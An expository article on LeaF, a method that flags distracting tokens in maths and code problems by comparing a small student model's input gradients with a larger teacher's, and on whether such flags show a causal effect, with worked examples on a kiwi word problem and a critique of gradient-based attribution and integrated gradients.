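# Finding Misleading Training Tokens by Comparing Student and Teacher Gradients, and Whether the Result Is Causal

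## What could it mean for a training token to cause a model's error?

A language model can fail on a mathematics problem because of words in the problem that have no bearing on the answer. One way to find such words automatically is to compare a small model that gets the problem wrong (the *student*) with a stronger one that gets it right (the *teacher*). The comparison estimates how strongly each model's output depends on each word. A word that matters a lot to the student but hardly at all to the teacher is suspected of causing the error. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Focus*, built the leading method of this kind, LeaF, which deletes the suspect words and trains the student on both the original and shortened problems.

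Guo and colleagues call the suspected tokens "confounding" and present deleting them as a way to recover the true causal relation between problem and answer. "Cause" can mean at least three things here, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. A token may mislead the student while it works through a prompt. A token may have taught the student the error during training. Or a token may be associated with the answer only because of how the training data happened to be produced.

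### Tokens, loss and gradients

A language model estimates, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of a word. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) write this estimate as $p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$, the probability of token $t_i$ given the tokens before it. To answer a question, the model starts from the user's text (the prompt), picks a next token, appends it and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives $p(Y \mid X)$, the probability of the whole answer $Y$ given the prompt $X$.

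The model can only do arithmetic, so it first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. It then combines the embeddings through many layers of multiplication and addition. Training adjusts the constants in those layers, which are called weights. The smallest student that Guo and colleagues used has about a billion of them.

Adjusting a model's parameters requires a measure of how wrong the model is. The usual measure is the loss, $\ell = -\log p(y^* \mid X)$, where $p(y^* \mid X)$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer $y^*$. The loss is 0.69 when this probability is 0.5, 4.6 when it is 0.01, and zero when it is 1.

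A gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when some other quantity changes slightly. Two gradients matter for this subject, and it is easy to run them together:

- The *input gradient*, $\partial \ell / \partial e_i$, is the rate of change when the embedding $e_i$ of one token moves and the weights stay fixed. Its size gives one number per token. LeaF compares these numbers between student and teacher.
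- The *weight gradient*, $\partial \ell / \partial \theta$, is the rate of change when the weights $\theta$ move and the text stays fixed. Training uses it to shift the weights, a small step at a time, in the direction that lowers the loss.

The input gradient describes how the model's behavior would change if the text were slightly different, while the weight gradient describes how its behavior on the same text would change if its weights were slightly different.

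Distillation is training in which the student copies a teacher. The student adjusts its whole list of next-token probabilities towards the teacher's list, where ordinary training would only push up the one correct token. The loss is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \parallel p_S) = \sum_t p_T(t) \log \frac{p_T(t)}{p_S(t)},$$

which is zero when the two lists agree and grows as the student gives little probability to tokens that the teacher favours. In one of LeaF's set-ups, students of one and three billion weights copy a teacher of seventy billion.

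### Oliver's kiwis

The example throughout is a problem from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are slightly smaller than usual. What is his total for the three days?

The five small kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Mirzadeh and colleagues show responses from OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B, which both subtract the small kiwis and get 185. Did the clause about size cause the error?

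**The deletion effect.** Would this student answer correctly if the clause were absent from the prompt? Write $A$ for the clause and $X \setminus A$ for the problem without it. The weights stay fixed, and the deletion effect is

$$\Delta_{\text{del}} = \log p_\theta(y^* \mid X \setminus A) - \log p_\theta(y^* \mid X).$$

A positive value means the clause made the correct answer less likely. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also define a token's influence by how removing it changes the output, but they measure the probability of what the model actually wrote, while the formula above tracks the correct answer. For a model that writes out its reasoning first, it is simpler to sample many attempts and compare success rates with and without the clause. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Seirênes*, where they train a model to write distracting hints. The reward for a hint is the success rate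 on the clean problem minus the success rate with the hint added. They note that if the model rarely solves the clean problem, a failure with the hint present is weak evidence against the hint.

Deleting a clause removes its meaning, but it also shortens the prompt and takes out a number, so a careful deletion test needs a control. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, built one for problems like Oliver's by replacing the distracting clause with a neutral description that has the same length and numerals. They then copied internal states between runs of Llama-3.3-70B, the model that LeaF uses as a teacher, and traced the failure to the stage where the model chooses which operations to perform, after it has stripped away the story and before it has filled in the numbers. In Oliver's case, that would mean the clause adds a subtraction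 to the plan. Scaling certain components by a single multiplier, without retraining, corrected 51% of the failures.

**The training effect.** Would the trained student still make the error if the phrase had been absent from its training data, or if training had ignored it? Here the prompt stays as it is and the weights change. Let $\theta(D)$ be the weights after training on the data $D$, and $D'$ the same data without the phrase:

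$$\Delta_{\text{train}} = \log p_{\theta(D')}(y^* \mid X) - \log p_{\theta(D)}(y^* \mid X).$$

Measuring this directly takes a second training run. There is good reason to think training data affect distractibility in general. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that training on problems with strong distractors improved performance, including on problems unlike those in training. But that result concerns a whole training set and doesn't show which tokens taught a model without that training to be distractible.

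The training tokens that LeaF flags come from problems it is about to train the student on, and it picks problems that the student already fails. The student learned to fail from earlier data, which LeaF never inspects.

The **corpus question** is whether the phrase goes with certain answers in the data only because something else produces both. It doesn't involve a model. For example, a workbook's subtraction chapter might be full of stories about sorting fruit, with remarks about size. Those remarks would predict subtraction even in problems where the size of the fruit doesn't affect the answer, because the choice of chapter produces both the remarks and the subtractions. One would call that correlation spurious.

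### How the answers come apart

Suppose a student answers 185 to Oliver's problem, and 190 once the clause about size is removed. Suppose also that its training data contain many problems about rotten or stolen fruit, in which "but five of them" did call for a subtraction, and no remarks about size. The size remark then has a large deletion effect but no training effect, because it never appeared in training. Nothing in the corpus is spurious either, since rotten fruit does reduce the number of good ones. The student has overgeneralized from correct examples. Mirzadeh and colleagues offer a similar guess, that the models' training sets included similar examples in which subtraction was the right move.

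A student trained on the workbook may learn to subtract whenever a problem says that fruit is small, in which case the answer to all three questions is yes. Another student, trained on the workbook and better data, may learn to ignore remarks about size. The spurious correlation is still in the corpus, but it doesn't cause an error, and deleting the clause from Oliver's problem doesn't change this student's answer.

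A training effect can also exist without a deletion effect. Suppose a student learns from the workbook to subtract a few pieces of fruit from every harvest. Deleting the clause from the prompt doesn't correct this student's total for Oliver, but leaving the workbook out of its training would have prevented the error.

### How much irrelevant text lowers accuracy

Only the deletion effect has been easy to measure. An experimenter adds an irrelevant sentence to a clean problem and compares the two versions. This gives the same comparison as starting with the longer version and deleting the sentence.

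Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 grade-school problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve and added one irrelevant sentence to each, such as a character's shoe size. When OpenAI's code-davinci-002 wrote out its steps, it solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved 63.1% when the added sentence was on the problem's own topic and 80.7% when it was on another topic. Any rewording would probably have caused some of the drop, because Shi and colleagues chose problems that the model could already solve. At least one of twenty sampled attempts was still right for 99.7% of the problems, so the added sentence mostly shifts probability from right answers to wrong ones.

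Mirzadeh and colleagues addressed the worry about rewording by changing the names and numbers first and then adding the clause. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o, from 80.7% to 18.0% for the small Phi-3-mini, and from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one that writes a long chain of working before it answers). Some of the added clauses are debatable. In one problem, the question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each, and a reasonable person might think the donation should count.

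Later reasoning models, at least the large ones, lose less accuracy when distracting text is added. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave such models problems from the 2025 AIME, an American competition for secondary-school students. They added a random document, an unrelated chat, or a "hard negative", which is text that another model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

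| Model (accuracy in %) | Clean | Random document | Unrelated chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 73.3 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 56.0 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 41.0 | 31.1 | 30.8 | 26.7 |

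The 2025 AIME has only thirty problems, so the six points that Gemini-2.5-Pro loses when a random document is added amount to about two problems. The drop of up to 80% that Lee and colleagues report is an average over eleven datasets of several kinds, so it is weak evidence about mathematics. Adding a whole document is also a cruder change than adding one clause about small kiwis.

Distractors designed to mislead still lower the accuracy of strong models. Hints from Zhang and colleagues' trained model, which has only four billion weights, cut the accuracy of leading closed GPT and Gemini models on mathematics by roughly 4 to 5 points. In logic puzzles, the effect of irrelevant rules varies a good deal between models. *QMFOL* (2026) reports that twenty irrelevant rules lowered GPT-5.4-High's accuracy from 98.09% to 96.35% and a Claude model's from 85.94% to 76.56%. GPT-5.4-High also solved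 one puzzle with five irrelevant rules that it had failed without them, so either deleting irrelevant rules can cause an error or the single run was misleading. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), several open models of 9 to 27 billion weights made no errors with 128 irrelevant rules, but deepseek-r1:14b fell to 65% accuracy with 64.

The effect is still large in models the size of LeaF's students, which have one to three billion weights. *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on Bangla word problems with and without added distractors. Reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points. The three-billion-weight Qwen 2.5, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one problem set. Weak Bangla may explain some of that drop, but probably not all of it, because both versions of each problem are in Bangla.

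### What a method has to deliver

These benchmarks add irrelevant text at known locations. In an ordinary training problem, nobody knows which text is irrelevant, and trying every deletion takes a lot of compute. A problem of 100 tokens contains 5,050 contiguous stretches that could be deleted, and testing each one requires a separate run of the model.

A method for locating misleading tokens therefore has to score each token with less computation than deleting every token in turn. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define token attribution as a function that scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. They test the scores by deleting the high-scoring parts, which should lower the probability of the output. They say a gradient approximates the effect of removal but takes considerable computation and memory.

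A score only ranks candidate tokens. Saying that a token caused an error requires further evidence, and the kind of evidence depends on which of the three claims is being made. A deletion effect requires rerunning the model without the token, preferably compared with a run that puts filler of equal length in its place. A training effect requires a second training run, or a trustworthy estimate of its result. A claim about the corpus requires facts about how the problems and their answers were written, which neither model's input gradients contain.

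LeaF scores tokens by comparing gradients and checks the flagged tokens by deleting them. In their pilot experiment, Guo and colleagues removed the flagged tokens from problems the student had failed, then reran the same student without retraining it. Average accuracy on the mathematics problems rose by more than 20%. They attribute the original failures to spurious correlations in the training data, so they are using a deletion experiment to answer the corpus question.

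## How does comparing a student's and a teacher's gradients flag tokens?

LeaF finds the suspect tokens and makes the shortened problems in its first stage, and trains the student in its second.

The first stage starts by selecting only problems that the teacher solves and the student fails. If the student solves a problem, there is no error to explain, and if the teacher fails it too, the teacher's gradients are a poor guide to which words matter. For their pilot experiment on mathematics, Guo and colleagues took from Numina-CoT, a public collection of problems with worked solutions, 12,000 problems that the teacher had solved. They drew 3,000 from each of four sources, ranging from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions, and kept the ones that the student got wrong. They did the same with 12,000 programming tasks. Llama-3.3-70B was the teacher for the Llama students, and the 72-billion-weight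 Qwen2.5 was the teacher for a Qwen student with 1.5 billion weights.

This filter is a little noisy, because when a student solves a problem in only half of its attempts, the filter's result depends on which attempt counts.

### From gradients to a score

For each token $x_i$ of a problem $X$, LeaF computes the size of the input gradient in both models. The weights are $\theta_T$ for the teacher and $\theta_S$ for the student, and the numbering of the equations is that of Guo and colleagues' paper:

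$$g_i^{(T)} = \left|\frac{\partial \ell(x_i \mid X; \theta_T)}{\partial x_i}\right|, \qquad g_i^{(S)} = \left|\frac{\partial \ell(x_i \mid X; \theta_S)}{\partial x_i}\right| \tag{2}$$

The end of this section covers some gaps in the notation. The absolute value discards the direction of the change, so a word that helps the student and a word that harms it can get the same number.

Gradients are useful here because they take little compute. A single backward pass, which works back from the loss through the model's layers, gives the gradient for every token in the problem. LeaF therefore needs one pass per model for each problem, rather than a separate run for each stretch of text that might be deleted.

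The raw numbers of two models aren't comparable. The student's gradients might all be ten times the teacher's, and this would tell us nothing about which words matter to either. So LeaF rescales each model's gradients to run from 0 to 1 within the problem. If $m_T$ and $M_T$ are the teacher's smallest and largest gradients in the problem, the formula for the teacher is

$$\hat g_i^{(T)} = \frac{g_i^{(T)} - m_T}{M_T - m_T} \tag{3}$$

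and likewise for the student. It then subtracts the student's value from the teacher's:

$$\Delta \hat g_i = \hat g_i^{(T)} - \hat g_i^{(S)} \tag{4}$$

A negative difference means that the token ranks higher on the student's scale than on the teacher's. Finally, LeaF rescales the differences to run from 0 to 1 as well, and flags every token whose score is at or below a threshold $\tau$. With $d_{\text{low}}$ and $d_{\text{high}}$ for the lowest and highest differences in the problem, the condition is

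$$\frac{\Delta \hat g_i - d_{\text{low}}}{d_{\text{high}} - d_{\text{low}}} \le \tau \tag{5}$$

This example uses five words from the problem about Oliver's kiwis, with invented gradients. The teacher's gradients are largest for "twice" and "Friday", which are needed to work out Sunday's harvest, while the student's gradient is largest for "smaller".

| | Sunday | twice | Friday | smaller | total |
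|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's gradient | 2 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Student's gradient | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Teacher, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Student, rescaled | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.875 | −0.125 |
| Score | 0.64 | 1 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.55 |

A threshold of 0.10 flags "smaller" and nothing else, which is the intended result. (The threshold is a position on the score's scale, so 0.10 doesn't mean that LeaF flags a tenth of the tokens.)

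High scores are also informative, but LeaF doesn't use them. "Twice" scores 1 because the teacher depends on it far more than the student does. Depending too little on such a word could plausibly lead the student to a wrong answer, and Guo and colleagues saw something similar in the example that motivated the method. In that example, a problem about bartering, the teacher's large gradients fell on the sentence that says how many containers of blueberries trade for two zucchinis, while the student's were spread over the text. Guo and colleagues describe this as a difference in attention and propose to correct it by removing distracting text. But removing words that influence the student too much is at best an indirect way to make it use a sentence it relies on too little.

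"Attention" is a loose word here. In a language model, it usually refers to the internal numbers that determine how much each position draws on every earlier one, but Equations 2 to 5 don't use those numbers.

### The second rescaling always finds a suspect

Now suppose the student's gradients are 2, 10, 6, 3.1 and 4. Only the gradient for "smaller" differs from the teacher's, which is 3. After the first rescaling, the two models differ on "smaller" by 0.0125 and agree on every other token. Equation 5 then stretches this gap to the full range from 0 to 1, giving scores of 1, 1, 1, 0 and 1. The threshold of 0.10 therefore flags "smaller" again, even though the student's gradients are almost identical to the teacher's.

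The same thing happens with practically any numbers. The token with the lowest difference gets a score of 0, however small that difference is, and no usable threshold is below 0. The only exception is when all the differences are equal, because equation 5 then divides by zero. This requires the two rescaled lists to match exactly. The student's top token has a rescaled value of 1 for the student and at most 1 for the teacher, so its difference can't be positive. Likewise, the difference for the teacher's top token can't be negative. If all the differences are equal, they must therefore be zero. Two different models will almost never produce exactly the same rescaled values, so nearly every problem that passes the filter has at least one flagged token.

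The same threshold corresponds to a different cut-off in each problem. In the first example, a threshold of 0.10 flags any token with a difference of −0.74 or lower. In the second, −0.011 is enough. An absolute cut-off, such as a difference of −0.5 or lower, would have flagged "smaller" in the first example and nothing in the second. Guo and colleagues list the fixed threshold among the method's limitations, but choosing a different threshold for each problem wouldn't help. The lowest score is always zero, so any threshold that isn't negative would still flag at least one token.

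The second example is extreme, because LeaF only uses problems where the two models give different answers, and on those problems their gradients probably differ more than they do in the example. But a student can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with distracting words. If it sets up Oliver's problem correctly and then gets 2 × 44 wrong, no word in the problem has misled it, but equation 5 still flags a token as possibly misleading.

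The first rescaling has a weakness of its own, because it depends on each model's largest gradient. Go back to the first example and change one number, so that the student's gradient for "twice" is 90 instead of 5. This squeezes the student's other values towards 0:

| | Sunday | twice | Friday | smaller | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Student, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
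| Difference | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.45 |

The threshold of 0.10 now flags "Sunday", "twice" and "smaller". Both models react most to "twice", which the problem needs to stay the same problem, and least to "Sunday". The difference for "smaller" is positive, so the teacher now reacts to it more than the student does, relative to each model's range.

The method is supposed to find tokens that matter to the student but hardly matter to the teacher. Equation 5 selects the tokens with the lowest gradient differences in the problem, without checking that either condition holds. These tokens meet both conditions only if the two sets of gradients happen to have suitable distributions.

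### The deletion test

LeaF treats a flagged token as a confounding token only if both models answer correctly once it is removed. This check is the only step that can reject every candidate in a problem.

Requiring the teacher as well as the student to answer correctly guards against deletions that change the answer. If LeaF removes "twice", Oliver picks as many kiwis on Sunday as on Friday, and the total becomes 44 + 58 + 44 = 146. A competent teacher will answer 146, which doesn't match the recorded answer of 190, so the deletion is rejected. Removing "Sunday" leaves a clumsy sentence but the same answer, so the teacher will probably pass, and the outcome depends on whether the student does too. Removing only "smaller" leaves "five of them are slightly than usual", which no longer describes size but still contains a "five" that the student could subtract.

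The pilot experiment had no separate deletion test to filter out failures, so the gain that Guo and colleagues report there is evidence about the gradient scores alone.

### What to cut, and how much at once

A problem usually has several flagged tokens, some next to each other and some apart. Guo and colleagues define two ways to remove them. $A$ denotes the set of all flagged tokens in a problem.

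- *Collective pruning* removes all of them together, which gives a single shortened problem $X \setminus A$.
- *Span pruning* removes one unbroken run of flagged tokens, $A_i$, and leaves the other runs in place. This gives one shortened problem $X \setminus A_i$ for each run.

Suppose the scores flag "five" and "smaller than usual" in the clause "but five of them are slightly smaller than usual". Collective pruning leaves "but of them are slightly". Span pruning produces two copies, one with "but of them are slightly smaller than usual" and the other with "but five of them are slightly". None of the three results is a grammatical sentence. The method scores individual tokens rather than clauses, so pruning removes the whole remark only if every token in it falls below the threshold.

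Guo and colleagues suspect that removing everything at once makes the text incoherent, and they chose span pruning after it gave better results on one mathematics benchmark.

But removing one run at a time can miss harmful runs when any one of them is enough to cause the error. Suppose that the word "five" is enough to make the student subtract, and that "smaller than usual" is also enough, because the student then looks for a number to take away and finds one elsewhere in the problem. Removing either run leaves the other in place, so the student still gets the problem wrong. Both runs therefore fail the deletion test, even though removing them together would have corrected the answer. Collective pruning can lead to the opposite mistake, where one harmful run makes the whole set appear harmful.

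The condition that both models must succeed applies to a single token, while span pruning removes whole spans of consecutive tokens. The natural way to combine them is to test each span as a unit, which would also reduce compute. A problem with three flagged spans would then need three reruns of each model.

### Words in the model's own working

Each new token of a solution depends on the ones already written, so words in the solution can mislead the model just as words in the problem can. If a solution begins "On Sunday he picks 88 kiwis, five of them small", cutting the remark about size from the problem no longer removes it from the model's input.

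For this reason LeaF comes in two versions. Instruction-level pruning removes flagged tokens only from the problem. Response-level pruning also searches earlier parts of the response. To do this, Guo and colleagues split the response into two or three segments. With two segments, the problem and the first segment are the context for the second. With three, the first segment can be added to the problem as context for the second, and the first two can be added as context for the third.

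A flag means something somewhat different in the response, which in distillation is normally a good solution for the student to learn from. A flagged word there is likely to be part of a correct argument, and deleting it may remove a result that later steps need. If LeaF cuts "88" from the working, the model has to calculate Sunday's harvest again before it can add up the total. A number in the problem can be irrelevant, as the five small kiwis are, but intermediate results in a well-written solution are usually there because a later step depends on them. The deletion test would therefore probably reject more candidates in the response, at least where the solution is concise.

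### Training on both versions

The second stage is distillation on the original and the shortened problems together. Guo and colleagues call the shortened problems counterfactual samples. With $p_T$ and $p_S$ for the two models' probabilities, and a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid X) \parallel p_S(\cdot \mid X)\big) + (1-\lambda)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid X \setminus A_i) \parallel p_S(\cdot \mid X \setminus A_i)\big).$$

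The first term is ordinary distillation, and it is the only term left when $\lambda = 1$. In the second term, both models read the shortened problem, so the teacher provides new targets for it. This is another reason to require that the teacher still solve the problem correctly after the deletion. Otherwise, the student would be copying a wrong solution.

All the students are trained conventionally, with three passes through the data and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The weights are updated after every 64 examples for the Llama students and every 32 for the Qwen student. The published table of settings doesn't include a value for $\lambda$.

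The loss in this stage compares what the two models predict, first with the flagged words present and then with some of them absent. It has no term for attention or gradients and never penalizes the student for reacting to a flagged word. It therefore doesn't directly align the student's attention with the teacher's focus, although the abstract of Guo and colleagues describes the stage that way. In Oliver's case, the student sees solutions that lead to 190 in both versions. It may learn from this that the remark about size makes no difference, or it may just learn to solve both versions without changing how it treats such remarks elsewhere.

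The flags also date from before this training. The student's gradients change as its weights change, so a new comparison may no longer flag a word that the student overreacted to at the start.

### What equation 2 leaves open

Equation 2 differentiates $\ell(x_i \mid X)$, which looks like the loss on the token $x_i$ itself, given the problem, but the method can't be computing that. Llama and Qwen models predict each token only from the tokens before it, so changing a token's own input embedding doesn't affect its probability. Taken literally, equation 2 gives zero for every token in both models, and equation 3 then divides zero by zero.

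The intended loss is presumably the loss on text after $x_i$, since a token's embedding affects the predictions for everything that follows it. But "text after $x_i$" could refer to more than one stretch of text, and the loss on each would measure something different.

One option is to measure how each token affects the prediction of the rest of the problem. Standard training code computes the loss over a whole text by predicting each token from the ones before it, so these gradients would be easy to compute. But the gradient for "smaller" would then mostly reflect how much that word helps predict "than usual" and the question that follows. A model could be very sensitive to the word in this sense and still ignore it when working out the total. The last token of the problem would always get a gradient of zero, because no problem text comes after it.

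Another option is to compute the loss on the correct solution. The gradient would then measure how sensitive that loss is to each word of the problem, which suits the method's purpose much better. A third option is to compute the loss on each model's own answer. This would show which words the student's wrong answer depends on, but it would score the student and the teacher on different texts, so some of the differences in equation 4 would come from the texts rather than from how the models process the problem.

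The response-level version makes the first candidate less likely, because it is meant to find words that disturb the generation of later text. It doesn't distinguish between the other two.

The paper also doesn't specify how a gradient becomes a single number. An embedding often holds thousands of numbers, and its gradient is a list of the same length. Equation 2 puts absolute value signs around this list, which could mean several things. For example, two tokens with four-number embeddings might have gradients (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5).

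| Way of reducing the list to one number | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the absolute values | 4 | 6 |
| Length of the vector (root of the sum of squares) | 4 | 3 |
| Largest absolute value | 4 | 1.5 |

The first rule ranks the second token higher, while the other two rank the first token higher. The later rescaling can't resolve this disagreement because it preserves the order of the tokens within each model. Vector length is a common choice in token attribution and would be a reasonable guess here.

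Guo and colleagues list a GitHub repository for their code, RUCBM/LeaF, which is the obvious place to look for both choices. Anyone who reimplements the method from the equations alone has to make those choices themselves, and could flag different words with the same two models.

A smaller ambiguity is whether tokens are removed or masked. Guo and colleagues write of pruning and removing in some places and of masking in others. Removing a token shifts every later token one position earlier, while masking normally keeps the position and hides or replaces its content. Their notation, $X \setminus A$, suggests removal.

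## When does a token's gradient predict the effect of removing it?

LeaF ranks tokens by their gradients and deletes the ones it flags. But a gradient describes the model's response to a tiny change in a token's embedding, and deleting the token is a large change. The gradient therefore predicts the effect of deletion only under fairly restrictive conditions.

### From a small change to a removal

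Hold the model fixed, along with every token of the prompt except one. The loss then depends only on that token's embedding $e$. Now replace $e$ with a baseline $b$, some list of numbers that stands for "no word here". If the loss followed a straight line from $e$ to $b$, its change would be the slope times the step:

$$\ell(b) - \ell(e) \approx g \cdot (b - e), \qquad g = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial e}.$$

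The deletion effect $\Delta_{\text{del}}$ is how much the loss falls when the token is removed, so its estimate is $g \cdot (e - b)$, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The estimate is positive for a harmful token and negative for a helpful one. If the baseline $b$ is all zeros, the estimate becomes $g \cdot e$, or "gradient times input".

LeaF uses only the size of $g$, which leaves out both the sign of the effect and the direction of the step. Take three words from the problem about Oliver's kiwis, with invented two-number embeddings and a baseline of zeros:

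| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Length of gradient | Estimated deletion effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smaller | (2, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 2.0 |
| twice | (1, 3) | (−0.8, −0.6) | 1 | −2.6 |
| Sunday | (4, −3) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0 |

On these estimates, removing "smaller" makes the correct answer about seven times as likely, removing "twice" makes it about thirteen times less likely, and removing "Sunday" has no effect. The gradient has the same length in all three cases, so a score based on length doesn't distinguish the words.

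The estimated effect is at most the length of the gradient times the length of the step, so a tiny gradient implies a tiny estimated effect. A large gradient only implies that the loss is steep in some direction, which may not be the direction of removal. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, which would make the estimate a sixty-fourth of its limit. Embeddings and gradients aren't random, but they needn't be aligned either.

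Keeping the sign and direction would add almost no computation, because the dot product uses the same backward pass as the gradient's length. The result would still be a linear estimate, and its error grows roughly with the square of the step size for short steps and has no general limit for long ones.

Deleting a token also differs from replacing it. Deletion puts no embedding in the token's place, shifts the later tokens, and makes the model spread its attention over fewer tokens. The gradient therefore approximates the effect of replacing the token, which in turn approximates the effect of deleting it.

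### Flat stretches and duplicate cues

A word's gradient can be zero even when removing the word would raise the loss, a problem usually called saturation. Suppose $a$ is how strongly a useful word registers with the model, and the loss is $\max(0, 1 - a)$. The loss falls until $a$ reaches 1, then stays at 0. At $a = 2$ the gradient is 0, yet setting $a$ to 0 raises the loss to 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, demonstrate the problem with one minus this function. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, because the product is still 0, and *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) lists gradient times input among the methods that saturation affects.

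Real losses rarely go completely flat, but they come close. If the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-a})$ and $a = 4$, the straight-line estimate is that removing the word will raise the loss by 0.07. The actual rise is 0.67, more than nine times as much.

Saturation can hide harmful words too. Let the loss be $\min(1, a)$, so that a distractor does all of its damage by the time $a$ reaches 1. At $a = 2$ its gradient is 0, although removing it would bring the loss from 1 down to 0. A student that has completely fallen for the remark about small kiwis may thus have a small gradient on it, and LeaF would then have little reason to flag the remark. In the teacher, saturation on a word that the problem needs makes the word look as if the teacher ignores it. (A confident teacher may have small gradients on every word, which raises further problems for the comparison between models.)

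Gradients can also miss the joint effect of removing duplicate cues, such as "five" and "smaller than usual" when either is enough to mislead the student. Suppose the two cues have strengths $c_1 = c_2 = 1$ and the loss is $\min(1, c_1 + c_2)$. Both gradients are 0, which is correct for removing either cue alone. Removing both lowers the loss from 1 to 0, but the two estimates still add up to 0.

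Duplicates can also make the gradient overestimate the effect of removing a cue. If the student uses only the stronger of two cues, the loss might be $\max(c_1, c_2)$, with $c_1 = 1.1$ and $c_2 = 1$. The gradient with respect to $c_1$ is 1, so the predicted drop in loss from removing the first cue is $1 \times 1.1 = 1.1$. The loss actually falls by 0.1, because the student then uses the second cue.

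Some evidence suggests that this matters in real text. Rafiuddin (2026), in *MaskLoRA*, ranked the tokens of each input with several methods and split them into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half. The paper tested BERT and RoBERTa, two families of older and smaller language models, on text classification and finding answers in a passage. With only the half that had the larger gradients, the models kept 98.1% of their performance. But removing that half changed only 36.9% of the answers, so the other half was often enough to produce the same answer.

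Part of that is luck, because a model choosing between two or three labels will often pick the same one even without useful information. Redundancy isn't the whole explanation either, because the gradient ranking evidently missed tokens that the answers depended on. Removing the half chosen by attention changed 42.3% of the answers, and removing the half chosen by Rafiuddin's own method changed 59.3%.

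### Averaging the gradient along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with saturation by taking the gradient at many points between a baseline $x'$ and the actual input $x$, and averaging. For an output $F$ and the $i$-th number in the input, their method, integrated gradients, computes

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

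This method gives the correct change in the loss $\max(0, 1 - a)$ when the word moves $a$ from 0 to 2. The slope is −1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is −0.5. Multiplying by the step of 2 gives −1, which matches the loss falling from 1 to 0.

The attributions of all the inputs always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the total change from the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Completeness doesn't determine how to divide this total among inputs that act together. Integrated gradients assigns 0.5 to each of the two duplicate cues above, although removing either one alone changes nothing.

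Integrated gradients can divide credit in a way that looks odd when inputs only work as a pair. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zeros, it gives all the credit to $x_1$, even though setting $x_2$ to 0 would also bring the function to 0. The Shapley–Shubik method, from economics, averages over every order of restoring the inputs and gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective and acknowledge that integrated gradients doesn't address interactions between inputs.

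The result also depends on the baseline. In the saturation example, a baseline of $a = 0$ gives the word an attribution of −1, while a baseline of $a = 1.5$ gives it 0. For images, a black picture naturally represents the absence of anything. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros, which doesn't correspond to any real word. They argue that zero is a sensible limit because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings. In 2019, *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* still described the choice of baseline as an open question. Comparing a student with a teacher makes the choice harder because their embeddings differ, so a zero vector may be a more unusual input for one than for the other.

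Integrated gradients can also take a lot of computation. Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 gradient computations per input to get within 5% of the exact integral, and up to 1,000 for a translation model. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) discusses a saturation effect along the path, which arises in the small example because half of the path lies on the flat stretch and contributes nothing. Deleting each token in turn from a 100-token problem takes 100 runs with no backward passes, so integrated gradients can take more computation than the test it is supposed to replace. If only one token differs between the input and the baseline, the integral equals the difference between two losses, which a single extra run gives directly.

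Integrated gradients has nevertheless found real problems in text models. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a classifier that predicts what type of answer a question calls for, and found that the classifier used the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. LeaF is meant to find similar cues.

### A password hidden in a long text

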